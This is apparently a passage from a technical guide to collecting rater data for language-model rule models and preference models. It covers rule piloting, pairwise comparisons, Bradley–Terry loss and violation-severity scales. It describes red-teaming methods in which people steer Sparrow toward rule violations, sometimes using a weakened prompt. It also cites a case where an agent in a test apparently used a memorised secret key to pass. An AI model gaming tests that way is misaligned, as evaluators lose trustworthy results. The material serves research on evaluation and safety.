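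More detail can also produce agreement on the wrong answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had a panel of models decide which written requirements an automated checker could verify. The researchers then added a decision procedure, rules for borderline cases and worked examples. The share of contested requirements fell by 30.9 percentage points for the EU's AI Act and by 19.6 points for the rules of FINRA, which oversees American brokers. It did not change for rules about the operation of AI agents. Although accuracy improved on some requirements, the study concludes that the added text made the models agree more while moving them further from the right answer. Raters can also agree on a wrong verdict, so a developer who uses agreement to judge a rule's quality also needs some responses whose correct verdict is already known.

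### Rules that conflict

Two rules can each be clear and still be impossible to follow together. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its costs, so a model can't both follow the instruction and give sound business advice.

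Zhang and colleagues collected responses from twelve models, including five from OpenAI. Three of the twelve, including one OpenAI model, then checked the OpenAI models' responses against the Model Spec. All five OpenAI models failed the check on 9.7% of the requests where their responses differed widely, compared with 0.7% of those where they responded alike. If models take such different approaches and all fail, the Model Spec itself may be at fault, and the researchers found that it was in some cases. For example, when a request could serve either research or harm, answering it went against the safety principles, and refusing it went against the instruction to "assume best intentions".

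The three judges often disagreed with each other as well. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. One dispute was about a response that used a simplified example to explain how banks decide on loans. OpenAI's o3 marked it as regulated advice because it lacked a disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational. The developer has to decide whether an explanation needs a disclaimer and add the decision to the rule, because nobody can settle the question by reading more carefully. The researchers designed the requests to cause trouble, so such disputes should be less common in ordinary use.

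Judges can also apply rules more leniently when given them together. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, first one at a time and then all at once. Between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts, and the verdicts were almost always more lenient with the full set. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a ten-year-old, and the response suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule on regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when given the full set.

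Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on the whole set of rules differs from the one implied by its judgements on each rule. This happened in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase arises because each added rule is another chance for error. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses on each rule, and the errors are independent. With two rules, about 4% of harmless responses get at least one false flag. With 57 rules, the share is 1 − 0.98^57, or 68%. Developers who count a response as bad if it breaks any rule face the same problem with human raters, and false flags increase with each rule they add.

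He et al. suggest borrowing methods from legal systems, which have long dealt with vague and conflicting rules. Legislators and agencies rewrite unclear provisions, and courts strike down those too vague to follow. When two laws conflict, a fixed ranking determines which prevails, such as federal law over state law in the United States. Courts also follow earlier decisions, much as raters can follow worked examples.

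Liao and colleagues have some evidence that ranking rules works. They used a model to revise their 57 rules, and the two best versions both contained an explicit priority order and exemptions for certain rules. These versions made the judge consistent on a further 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations, and made it inconsistent on only 4.0%.

Showing raters one rule at a time, as Sparrow's developers did in the probing task, keeps other rules from affecting the verdict. But a rater who sees only one rule can't resolve conflicts between rules, so the developer has to do it afterwards. Glaese and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a developer with separate verdicts can change which rules take priority without collecting new verdicts.

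### Rules derived from complaints

Developers whose models already make many mistakes can start writing rules from those. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an agent that answers customers' questions about a referral programme, in which people earn a bonus for inviting a friend. Professional assessors of support quality read 674 of its answers and commented on what was wrong. The mistakes included confusing the inviter with the friend, leaving out when a bonus would arrive, and ignoring customers' frustration.

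The researchers used a language model and their own reading to group the comments by type of error. They excluded matters of taste, such as disagreements about greetings or phrasing, and turned the recurring errors into 14 yes/no checks. To decide which to use in training, they ran every check on the agent's answers and on human operators' replies to the same customers. They kept a check only if it met two conditions:

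1. It flagged more than 5% of the agent's answers.
2. It flagged the agent clearly more often than the operators, with no overlap between the 95% confidence intervals.

Ten checks passed. Comparing the agent with experienced operators is a clever safeguard, because a check that flags both equally often may be too strict or may describe something that customers don't mind. The 5% threshold is harder to defend for constraints. If the agent leaked personal data in 2% of its answers, a check for such leaks would fall below the threshold, but that would be a poor reason to drop it.

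The checks replaced a single overall score for following the rules. After retraining, the share of outcomes that addressed what the customer needed rose from 60.5% to 70.5%, and the share of text answers with unsupported claims or broken rules fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. These improvements can't be attributed to the checks alone, because the new training also penalized answers that missed the customer's need. Stoianov and colleagues did not measure each check's contribution.

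Complaints are a good source of rules for common faults, but people complain only after they have seen a fault. A developer worried about rare but serious harm has to draw rules from the literature, as Sparrow's developers did.

### Drafting, piloting and revising a rule

A developer can combine these methods in the following order:

1. List the faults to prevent, using complaints for the common ones and published work on harms for the rare ones. Leave out matters of taste.
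2. Write one rule for each fault. Include what the model should do instead, when the rule applies, and any exceptions.
3. Look for pairs of rules that one response could not satisfy together, and decide which takes priority.
4. Collect responses that clearly break the rule, clearly follow it, or fall near the line. Agree on the right verdicts before any rater sees them.
5. Have several raters judge these responses independently and give a reason for each verdict.
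6. Find the cause of each disagreement, revise the rule, and test it on responses that played no part in the revision.
7. Keep a general rule in use, and go back to the first step when it catches something new.

Step 6 is easier if raters can say that they are unsure. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) discusses the difference between a reader who finds a rule unclear and several readers who each find it clear but disagree. These need different remedies:

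| What happens in the pilot | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Many raters are unsure | The rule lacks a definition, or raters can't see enough of the conversation | Add a definition or an example, or show more of the conversation |
| Raters are sure but disagree | The rule has two reasonable readings | Choose one and write it into the rule |
| Raters agree with each other but not with the settled verdicts | The wording does not express what the developer meant | Rewrite the rule, or reconsider the verdicts |
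| Raters flag something that is not in the response | The rating page is faulty | Fix the page and leave the rule alone |

The case in the last row is more common than one might expect. In a separate test by Stoianov and colleagues, human raters flagged errors in 139 of 1,025 answers because the rating page had corrupted the currency symbols.

The same team shows why the final test needs fresh responses. They revised the instructions for a language model that judged whether answers met customers' needs, using 276 answers that people had also judged. They kept an automatic revision only if it improved the model's detection of errors on those answers, then refined the text by hand. Kappa between the model and the human majority rose from 0.37 to 0.65 on the 276 answers. It rose slightly less, from 0.37 to 0.60, on 270 answers not used in the revision, which give a more believable estimate of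 the improvement.

Once the rule is stable, the settled cases can be used to train raters. Sparrow's raters first worked through five to ten examples written by the researchers, seeing the correct answer and an explanation after each one. The researchers also mixed in clear cases as checks, and used data only from raters who got at least 75% of them right.

Suppose a developer pilots Sparrow's rule on financial advice with the three index fund responses. Raters agree on A and C but split over B, which says that most people in this position buy an index fund, and raters on both sides are confident. The developer decides that hints count as advice, as in the earlier question, and rewrites the rule: "Do not tell users what to do with their money, even by saying what most people do. (But it is OK to explain investments or suggest an adviser.)"

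In the next batch, a user asks how people usually start investing, and the model answers that many buy index funds. Some raters mark this answer as a violation under the new wording, although the question was about people in general. The developer adds this case to the exceptions and runs the pilot again.

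## Collecting pairwise preferences

Once the questions and rules are ready, the developer collects pairwise preferences by sampling several responses to a prompt, putting them in some order, and asking a rater which is better. How the developer does each of these steps affects what a preference model can learn.

### Sampling and ordering the responses

Comparisons show raters' preferences only on points where the responses differ. If every response to the index fund question recommends buying one, the choices can't show whether raters mind recommendations.

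*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined seven preference datasets and found that these differences depend heavily on how the developers sampled the responses. Raters for two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models, sampled independently with a setting that increases variety, and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment's came from a single model told to write four responses with "diverse values", and these differed in content, such as whether they offered practical steps or advice about mindset. A developer interested in financial advice should therefore read some samples before paying for judgements, and make sure some pairs contain one response that gives advice and one that doesn't.

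The developer should also shuffle the order of the two responses, because raters may favour a position. In NVIDIA's dataset, described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second response may have made a stronger impression because raters read it last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Shuffling rules out the second explanation and spreads any remaining bias evenly over good and bad responses. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used a random order, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time.

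Another check is to repeat some pairs with the order reversed. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in several languages, did this for 10% of its comparisons and found that people's choices were more than 90% consistent on average.

People may also find a faster response more reliable regardless of its content, according to *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where the public compares language models. Developers can avoid this by generating both responses in advance and showing them together.

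### Choosing the question

The simplest question to ask raters is "Which response is better?" It gets a useful answer for almost any pair, but it leaves raters to decide how much each criterion matters. In an example from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response answers in full, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second less harmful, so two careful raters could easily disagree about which is better overall. Dai and colleagues therefore had raters compare helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The developer then has to decide explicitly how to combine the two.

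An even narrower question is "Which response breaks this rule less?" This works well for responses A and B, which both recommend an index fund, though A does so more bluntly. It works badly when both responses follow the rule, because raters then have to declare a tie or choose for some other reason, such as tone, and the developer may mistake that choice for information about the rule.

### Allowing ties and recording strength

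Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training language models, compares two common answer scales. One has five points with a tie in the middle. The other, which Anthropic used for early versions of Claude, has eight points and no tie, so the rater has to prefer one of the two responses.

Allowing ties lets raters report that two responses seem equally good, but it also lets them avoid difficult choices. HelpSteer2-Preference left ties out for this reason, hoping that raters would look harder for small differences. Three to five raters judged each pair, and the three most similar answers were averaged and rounded. Because raters sometimes disagreed, 22% of the samples still came out at zero, meaning no preference, and were excluded from training. A forced choice can therefore still reveal a tie if several people judge the pair, but with only one rater, a guess can't be distinguished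 from a real preference.

Raters can also record how strongly they prefer a response. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that if a rater strongly prefers C to A but only slightly prefers C to B, the developer can infer, without asking, that the rater prefers B to A. Strength also matters when a system has to choose between a safe option and a risky one, since a slight preference for the better outcome may not justify the risk.

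Wang and colleagues tested two ways of using preference strength on HelpSteer2-Preference. Giving strong preferences more weight in training raised a preference model's score from 91.5 to 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response. Requiring a larger gap between the two responses' scores when the preference was stronger left the RewardBench score at 91.5.

The main problem is that raters may not mean the same thing by "much better". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a later NVIDIA dataset with raters from two companies. One company's ratings clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while the other company's clustered around no overall preference. The first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements. But the second company's raters judged different prompts, in languages other than English,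 and the responses may have been closer in quality.

Kaufmann and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing strengths only within groups, such as the answers of a single rater. They can also use response times, since people often decide faster when they have a strong preference. Ten seconds might be quick for one rater and slow for another, but each rater's fastest choices are still likely to be their clearest. In simulations, the method matched standard training while using 61% to 83% of the data. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards strength.

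### Sparrow's preference task

Sparrow's raters usually chose between more than two responses. Glaese and colleagues describe the task as follows:

1. The rater reads an unfinished dialogue and decides whether the model should search the internet to support its next response.
2. The rater sees several possible responses. There were often four, two of them with evidence from the web.
3. For each response, the rater judges whether it is plausible. If it comes with evidence, the rater also judges whether the evidence supports it. If not, the rater judges whether facts from the internet could support it.
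4. The rater picks the best response, or flags all of them as poor. Some versions of the task also allowed ties.
5. The chosen response becomes part of the dialogue, which then continues.

The language model also wrote the user's messages, and raters chose the best of those in the same way.

Four-way choices were the largest group in the training data, at 32,405 of about 73,000 comparisons. Another 23,412 came from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind model that supported its answers with quotations. Picking the best of four responses gives three pairs, because the winner beats each of the others, but it doesn't show how the three losers compare. A full ranking of four, the kind of judgment InstructGPT's raters made, would give six pairs but take more work.

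Before training, the developers added to each pair a distractor, which was a response taken at random from elsewhere in the data. For the index fund question, it might be an explanation of tides. The preference model was trained to prefer the rater's chosen response to both the rejected one and the distractor. Responses written for a prompt are usually on topic, so raters' choices contain few examples of an off-topic response losing. The distractors provide such examples without extra work from raters.

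The preference model was also trained to predict the raters' answers about plausibility and support. Glaese and colleagues found that this improved its predictions of preferences. A similar auxiliary loss had not helped WebGPT, and the difference may be due to Sparrow's raters answering these questions about every response.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

Preference models usually learn from these choices through the Bradley–Terry model. If σ(x) stands for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the formula given earlier becomes

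P(B over A) = σ(r_B − r_A)

Training adjusts the preference model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the raters' choices. For one comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chooses A, it is 1.31. Either way, training raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, but the change is bigger when the rater chooses the response the model scored lower.

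Now let C have a score of 3. The table compares these scores with another set in which every score is five points lower:

| Comparison | With scores of 0, 1 and 3 | With scores of −5, −4 and −2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 − 0 = 1 | −4 − (−5) = 1 | 0.73 |
| C over B | 3 − 1 = 2 | −2 − (−4) = 2 | 0.88 |
| C over A | 3 − 0 = 3 | −2 − (−5) = 3 | 0.95 |

Both sets give the same probabilities and therefore the same loss. If the developer used zero as the cutoff for acceptability, C and B would be acceptable under the first set of scores, but all three would be unacceptable under the second.

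The same is true for choices between several responses. The probability of picking response b is then

P(b) = e^(r_b) / (sum of e^(r_i) over all the responses)

Adding a constant to every score multiplies the top and bottom by the same amount, which cancels out.

Scores also can't be safely compared across prompts. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) note in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that comparisons can determine scores, up to a shared constant, only if a chain of comparisons connects every pair of items. Raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain connects the index fund responses to responses about soup. The developer could add ten points to every index fund score but not to the soup scores without changing any predicted choice between responses to the same prompt. Training will give each prompt's scores some overall level, but the comparisons don't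 determine what that level should be.

This becomes a practical problem when every response is bad. In *PARIKSHA*, people still picked a winner in 53% of the comparisons where both responses contained made-up information. With a preference model trained on such choices, best-of-n selection may show the user the least bad response. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025), the number of unacceptable responses that got through more than doubled when n rose from 1 to 32, probably because a larger sample gives the preference model more chances to overrate a bad response.

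### Adding a zero point

Sparrow's "all poor" flag supplies some of the missing information. When a rater uses it, training treats the rater as having chosen an imaginary response with a score of 0 over all the real ones. For two responses, the predicted probability of this choice is

P(all poor) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Suppose a rater sees only A and B and flags both. The probability of this under the model is 0.21 with scores of 0 and 1, and 0.98 with scores of −5 and −4. The two sets of scores no longer fit the data equally well, so training lowers the scores of A and B.

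But a Sparrow score of 0 means roughly "average for this data", which is not quite the line between acceptable and unacceptable because the average response could be poor. The imaginary response is included only when the rater uses the flag, so a response can win an ordinary comparison without being compared with it. The developers also added a penalty that keeps the average score near zero.

Rho and Lee solve this by offering "reject all" as an option in every comparison and fixing its score at 0. When raters pick C, they now also choose it over rejection, which raises its score. A positive score means raters are more likely to accept the response than to reject it, and a negative score means the opposite. The standard can vary between prompts, since people may accept small errors in a story but not in a factual answer. In their experiments, a system that withheld responses scoring below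 a chosen threshold let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses than ordinary best-of-n.

Developers should not change the share of rejections before training, even to balance the data, because doing so shifts the scores. If raters reject everything in half the tasks and the developer discards two thirds of those rejections, Rho and Lee's formula implies that every score rises by log 3, or about 1.1. A response that should score −1 then appears acceptable. NVIDIA's two datasets let raters choose "Neither response is valid", but the developers excluded these judgements from training and so lost information about how good a response must be to be acceptable.

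Another solution is to label each response separately. Dai and colleagues asked raters to mark a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. Raters then compared the responses. The researchers trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses, and added this term to the loss for each response:

−log σ(s × cost), where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one

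This pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it. It has the same effect as comparing each response with an imaginary one whose cost is exactly zero. If the labels followed the financial rule, the costs of A and B would end up above zero and that of C below it.

Labelling each response separately gives the developer more information than Sparrow's flag, which marks both responses as poor. A rater who compares A with C can't use the flag, because C is good, so the comparison shows only that C is better. Separate labels also show that A is unacceptable. They require an extra judgement for every response, and these judgements are violation scores with only two levels.

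*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparisons still force the cost model to rate one of two harmless responses as more harmful. It gives examples of safe responses that Dai and colleagues' cost model classified as unsafe, and it trains its own cost model on individual safety labels. The two kinds of judgement are still compatible, since costs of −2 and −4 would satisfy both the comparison and the labels. But comparing the harmfulness of two harmless responses adds little useful information, so it makes sense to skip the comparison when both are labelled "safe".

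### What comparisons do well

Raters can compare responses without sharing a scale, so the developer doesn't have to teach them what each score means. Suppose a lenient rater would give the three index fund responses 4, 5 and 7 out of 7, while a strict one would give them 1, 2 and 4. They would still agree on all three comparisons. Comparisons also help when a rater becomes stricter during the day, because the rater judges both responses in a pair by the same standard.

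Pairwise comparison is especially useful for qualities that have no obvious line between good and bad. Lambert's lecture shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. It would be hard to defend giving one of them a 5 rather than a 6, but many readers could say which they prefer.

Comparisons can also show differences that are too small to appear in scores. HelpSteer2-Preference's raters scored each response from 1 to 5 before comparing the pair. When both responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Some of these preferences may be due to chance, because the researchers kept only the three most similar answers. If raters chose at random between the two "slightly better" options, three raters would all match a quarter of the time, and at least three out of five would always match. Many of the preferences were still plausibly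 real, since a five-point scale groups together responses that differ in quality. These small differences are valuable when a developer wants to slightly improve a model that is already good. Whether comparing also causes fewer mistakes than scoring depends on the task.

### When raters don't have the rule in front of them

A rater who hasn't been told about a rule can judge two responses carefully and still pick one that breaks it. Glaese and colleagues suspected that some of Sparrow's preference raters did this. When the researchers trained a version of Sparrow only on preference scores, raters preferred its responses much more often, but it also broke the rules more often when people tried to make it do so.

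That result shows that training on preferences alone can work against the rules, but it doesn't prove that this happened because the raters didn't know the rules. Glaese and colleagues also point out that Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical or financial advice, and that they had collected less data for some of the more sensitive rules. A developer could tell these explanations apart by showing the rules to half of the preference raters and comparing their choices with those of the rest.

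OpenAI had a similar problem. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which raters ranked responses to requests about self-harm. Some raters favoured responses that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. Raters may not think about where the user lives unless the instructions tell them to, for example with a rule such as "Do not assume which country the user is in". Mu and colleagues note that fixing such mistakes afterwards often means relabelling the data or collecting more, which is slow and expensive.

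Those raters' mistake was easy to describe once someone had noticed it. Movva and colleagues developed a way to look for unintended preferences without guessing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks the differences between responses into a limited number of recurring features. A language model then described each feature in words. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each one changed a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length:

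| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site where users compare models | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness | Expresses uncertainty or avoids a direct answer | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 points |

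These are correlations, so the features may not have caused the choices. For example, when Movva and colleagues read the sustainability examples, they found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the prompt. This is a more likely explanation than general hostility to environmentalism, since about 75% of Community Alignment's raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The raters were probably right to prefer the other response, but a preference model could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it. Similarly, raters who prefer direct answers may teach a model never to express uncertainty.

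Users' dislike of refusals was more clearly a problem. In the comparisons where it was strongest, one response correctly refused a toxic request, and users overwhelmingly chose the other, which was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the preference in up to 1,000 of these comparisons and retrained a preference model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its results on other tests did not get significantly worse. A developer can therefore repair preference data without replacing all of it, but someone first has to decide which preferences are wrong.

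Preference models can also exaggerate raters' tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language model graders on responses that differed in features such as structure, length, jargon and vagueness. The models preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time, and across all the features their choices conflicted with most people's in 39.4% of cases. The study traces these biases to the training data. The developer should therefore test the preference model as well as check that raters' choices look reasonable. For the financial rule, the developer could write pairs of responses that differ only in whether they tell the user what to do with the money, then check which one gets the higher score.

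## Collecting graded violation scores

To collect graded violation scores, a developer first needs enough responses that break the rule, then a scale for rating them, and finally a way to turn the ratings into a training signal.

### Getting the model to break a rule

Glaese and colleagues collected violation scores for Sparrow through adversarial probing, in which people try to make a model misbehave:

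1. The rater sees one rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and reads that Sparrow sometimes breaks it.
2. The rater picks a topic on which Sparrow might break the rule and starts a new conversation.
3. The rater keeps the conversation reasonable while steering Sparrow towards a violation.
4. The rater says whether Sparrow followed the rule, on the five steps from "definitely break" to "definitely follow".

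The rating covers the whole dialogue, so it doesn't show which response was at fault. Raters could skip any rule they found upsetting.

Probing produced 14,576 dialogues, and raters judged each against one or more rules. This table shows some of the ratings that Glaese and colleagues used to train the rule model, with the approximate number of violations that each rate implies:

| Sparrow must not... | Ratings | Violation rate | Violations |
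|---|---|---|---|
| Claim feelings or opinions | 4,302 | 41% | 1,760 |
| Pose as human | 2,476 | 33% | 820 |
| Give medical advice | 1,168 | 19% | 220 |
| Give financial advice | 1,013 | 16% | 160 |
| Make sexually aggressive statements | 284 | 13% | 37 |
| Make threats | 517 | 9% | 47 |
| Give specific legal advice | 1,022 | 8% | 82 |

Ordinary conversations would have produced far fewer violations than probing did. If one ordinary response in 1,000 gave legal advice, a developer would need about 82,000 ratings to find as many violations as Sparrow's raters found in 1,022 ratings. Even with probing, the rule model had only a few dozen examples of threats and sexual aggression to learn from.

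The rates don't show which rules Sparrow followed best, because the dialogues came from many versions of the model and the developers targeted the more harmful rules later in the project.

For their comparison of general and specific rules, Glaese and colleagues also made violations easier to provoke. In some of the dialogues, they gave the model a less safe prompt (the text that tells it how to behave). This prompt left out the description of Sparrow as respectful and polite, as well as examples in which Sparrow declined to give a political opinion or medical advice. Raters can collect more violations per hour from a weakened model, but these may be more blatant than those of the model that users will meet.

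Probing also can't show how often a model breaks a rule in ordinary use. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) estimated the rate of rare violations in a different setting by searching records of AI agents taking tests for signs that the tests were flawed. If 10% of the records showed a flaw, people would have to read about 1,000 to find 100 examples. So the researchers had language models flag suspicious records, and people checked some of the flagged and unflagged ones. They then weighted each checked record by the number of records it represented.

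A chatbot developer could do the same with ordinary conversations. Suppose a rule model flags 50 of 500 conversations. Raters check 25 flagged ones and find 10 violations, then check 25 unflagged ones and find 1. Each flagged conversation they checked represents 2, and each unflagged one represents 18, so the estimate is 10 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 38 violations, or 7.6%. Dividing the 11 violations by the 50 checks would give 22%.

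### Separating the prober from the judge

In Sparrow's probing task, the person who tried to make the model break a rule also judged whether the attempt had worked. That person knows the conversation well but may want the attempt to count as a success. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Google DeepMind project that gives the two jobs to different people. The prober receives a rule, a use case and a level of aggressiveness, and chooses a topic. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also name a demographic group to target.

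Two other people then rate the dialogue on a four-step scale and explain their ratings in writing. If their ratings differ by two or more steps, a third person reads the dialogue and both explanations and adds another rating. The researchers keep all three ratings. Medical professionals rate dialogues about medicine, and fact-checkers rate those about public affairs.

Arbitration sends the dialogues raters disagree on most to a third person, but it can miss disagreements that matter. If the four-point scale runs from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", "probably break" and "probably follow" are only one step apart, so two raters could give opposite verdicts without triggering arbitration. A developer who plans to reduce the scores to "break" and "follow" should send those dialogues to a third person too.

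### Certainty and severity

Sparrow's scale measures certainty, not severity, and the two can rank responses differently. For example, a fourth response to the index fund question, **Response D**, might remark that some people in this position borrow money and put it all into one promising company.

| Response | Certainty scale | Severity scale |
|---|---|---|
| A: invest all of it now | Definitely break | Low: the fund spreads the money over many companies |
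| B: most people in this position buy one | Probably break | Low: it points to the same purchase |
| C: explains index funds, suggests an adviser | Definitely follow | None |
| D: some people borrow and buy one company's shares | Probably break | High: the user could lose more than 5,000 pounds |

A and B are equally severe but differ in how certain it is that they are violations. A ranks higher than D on the certainty scale but lower on the severity scale.

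A developer with both certainty and severity scores can multiply them to estimate expected harm. If A has a 95% chance of being a violation and low severity counts as 1, its expected harm is 0.95. If D has a 60% chance and high severity counts as 5, its expected harm is 3. D therefore ranks above A, although certainty alone would put A first. The developer has to choose the severity values, but any choice that makes D much worse than A will give the same order.

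Raters can easily confuse certainty with severity because serious violations are often easy to recognise. They may also use "definitely" to mean "badly" unless the instructions rule it out. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which concerns harmful prompts, uses the labels "Completely Safe", "Uncertain Safe", "Uncertain Harmful" and "Completely Harmful". The word "uncertain" makes it clear that the middle labels are about certainty, but raters could still read "Completely Harmful" as a judgement of severity.

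### Scales that measure severity

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, present one of the largest public collections of severity labels, covering 265,000 pairs of a question and an answer. Raters mark a pair as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 19 categories of harm. They give an unsafe pair one or more of those categories and one of three levels:

| Level | Harm | Who has to respond | Example for privacy |
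|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight and limited, with no law broken | The people affected | Accidentally revealing a friend's contact details |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, or even death | Government or professional agencies | Disclosing people's health records without permission |
| Severe | Extremely serious harm to groups | National or international bodies | Leaking millions of sensitive records |

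Raters get examples like these for nearly every combination of category and severity level. Ji and colleagues give no example of a severe copyright violation or a minor case of human trafficking.

The levels are coarse because they have to cover everything from leaving a restaurant without paying to terrorism. Response D could cause one user to lose everything and still be rated no worse than "moderate". A developer who cares mainly about financial advice would need levels based on how much a user could lose.

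The raters also compared pairs of answers to the same question, 166,800 pairs in all. They judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately and gave a single overall preference. Their instructions were to rank two answers for safety even when both had the same severity level, unless the content was very similar. In one example, both answers explain how to break into a government database and both are rated "severe". The raters found the first more helpful and the second less harmful. The severity levels mark both answers as unacceptable, and the comparison records a difference too small for three levels to capture.

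GPT-4 suggested labels and explained them before the raters decided. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also makes agreement between raters harder to interpret, because the raters may have followed the same suggestion.

Severity was also harder for a model to learn than safety. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier that separated safe pairs from unsafe ones with 93% accuracy but predicted severity with 85% accuracy. It correctly identified 85% of moderate cases, 64% of severe ones and 47% of minor ones. It may have labelled many of the cases it got wrong as unsafe, but at the wrong level.

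Severity labels can show improvements that a count of violations would miss. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) rates prompts and responses separately from 0 to 3 for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, so a developer can see whether a model answers an extreme prompt with something milder. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI method for training models to give the safest useful answer instead of simply refusing. An analysis of severity found that the method moved responses from more severe categories of harm to less severe ones.

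In a separate evaluation for the same project, people rated responses as "unsafe", "borderline unsafe", "borderline safe" or "safe". "Borderline" could mean that the rater was unsure or that the response was only slightly unsafe, so instructions for such a scale should specify which meaning is intended.

### Two scales in one

Mohl and colleagues used a single scale for both certainty and impact when they rated flaws in tests of AI agents:

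| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evidence of a flaw |
| 1 | Possible flaw, but the evidence is inconclusive |
| 2 | Clear flaw that does not seem to affect the test's validity |
| 3 | Clear flaw that affects whether agents pass |

Scores rise from 0 to 2 as the rater becomes more certain of a flaw, and a 3 differs from a 2 only in the flaw's impact. The scale therefore has no score for a possible flaw that would be serious if confirmed.

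In one test, an agent had to attack a website. It appeared to remember a secret key from its training data and used the key to pass. If this counted as unfair access to the answer, it directly affected the result. The human grader wasn't sure it counted, so they gave the record a 1. They would have given a 2 for a clear flaw with no effect.

The scale is useful for deciding which tests to repair first, since time is better spent on confirmed flaws than on suspected ones. It would be a poor training target for a model that predicts harm, because the model would learn to rate every doubtful case as less harmful than every certain one.

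Mohl and colleagues counted scores of 2 and above as violations. Of 298 records that people had graded for one kind of flaw, 32 (11%) met this cutoff. Including scores of 1 would have raised the total to 63 (21%). People and models disagreed most often over whether a record deserved a 0 or a 1, and lowering the cutoff to 1 reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 89% to 73%. The higher cutoff gives more dependable labels, but it treats the case of the remembered key as a non-violation.

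*SEA-Guard* (2026), which uses language models to label content for safety in Southeast Asian languages, starts with the labels "Safe", "Sensitive" and "Harmful" and adds a step between each adjacent pair for doubtful cases. The five steps have severity values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the final score is the average of these values, weighted by the probability of each step. A response that is certainly "Sensitive" therefore scores 0.5, as does one that is equally likely to be "Safe" or "Harmful", although the second response should be reviewed again.

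Asking two questions avoids the problem:

- **Certainty:** "Does the response break the rule?" (Definitely / probably / unsure / probably not / definitely not)
- **Severity:** "If a user acted on this response, how much could they lose?" (Nothing / money they could afford to lose / more than they could afford)

It is better to ask about severity in a separate task, so that raters can't avoid the severity question by answering "no" when asked whether a response violated the rule.

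### Turning scores into training targets

Before training, Glaese and colleagues reduced Sparrow's five steps to two by merging "definitely break" with "probably break", merging the two "follow" steps, and discarding "unsure". Responses A and B would therefore get the same label, even though raters had scored them differently.

The rule model is a language model. Its input is a short text that introduces a conversation between a user and an AI system called Sparrow, gives the dialogue enclosed by two markers, and then quotes the rule in a question about whether Sparrow followed it. Training makes "Yes" more likely when the raters said "follow" and "No" more likely when they said "break". Because the rule comes after the dialogue, the model can process the dialogue once and reuse the result for every rule.

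The loss for this kind of training is binary cross-entropy. If y is 1 for a break and 0 for compliance, and p is the model's estimated probability of a break, then

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

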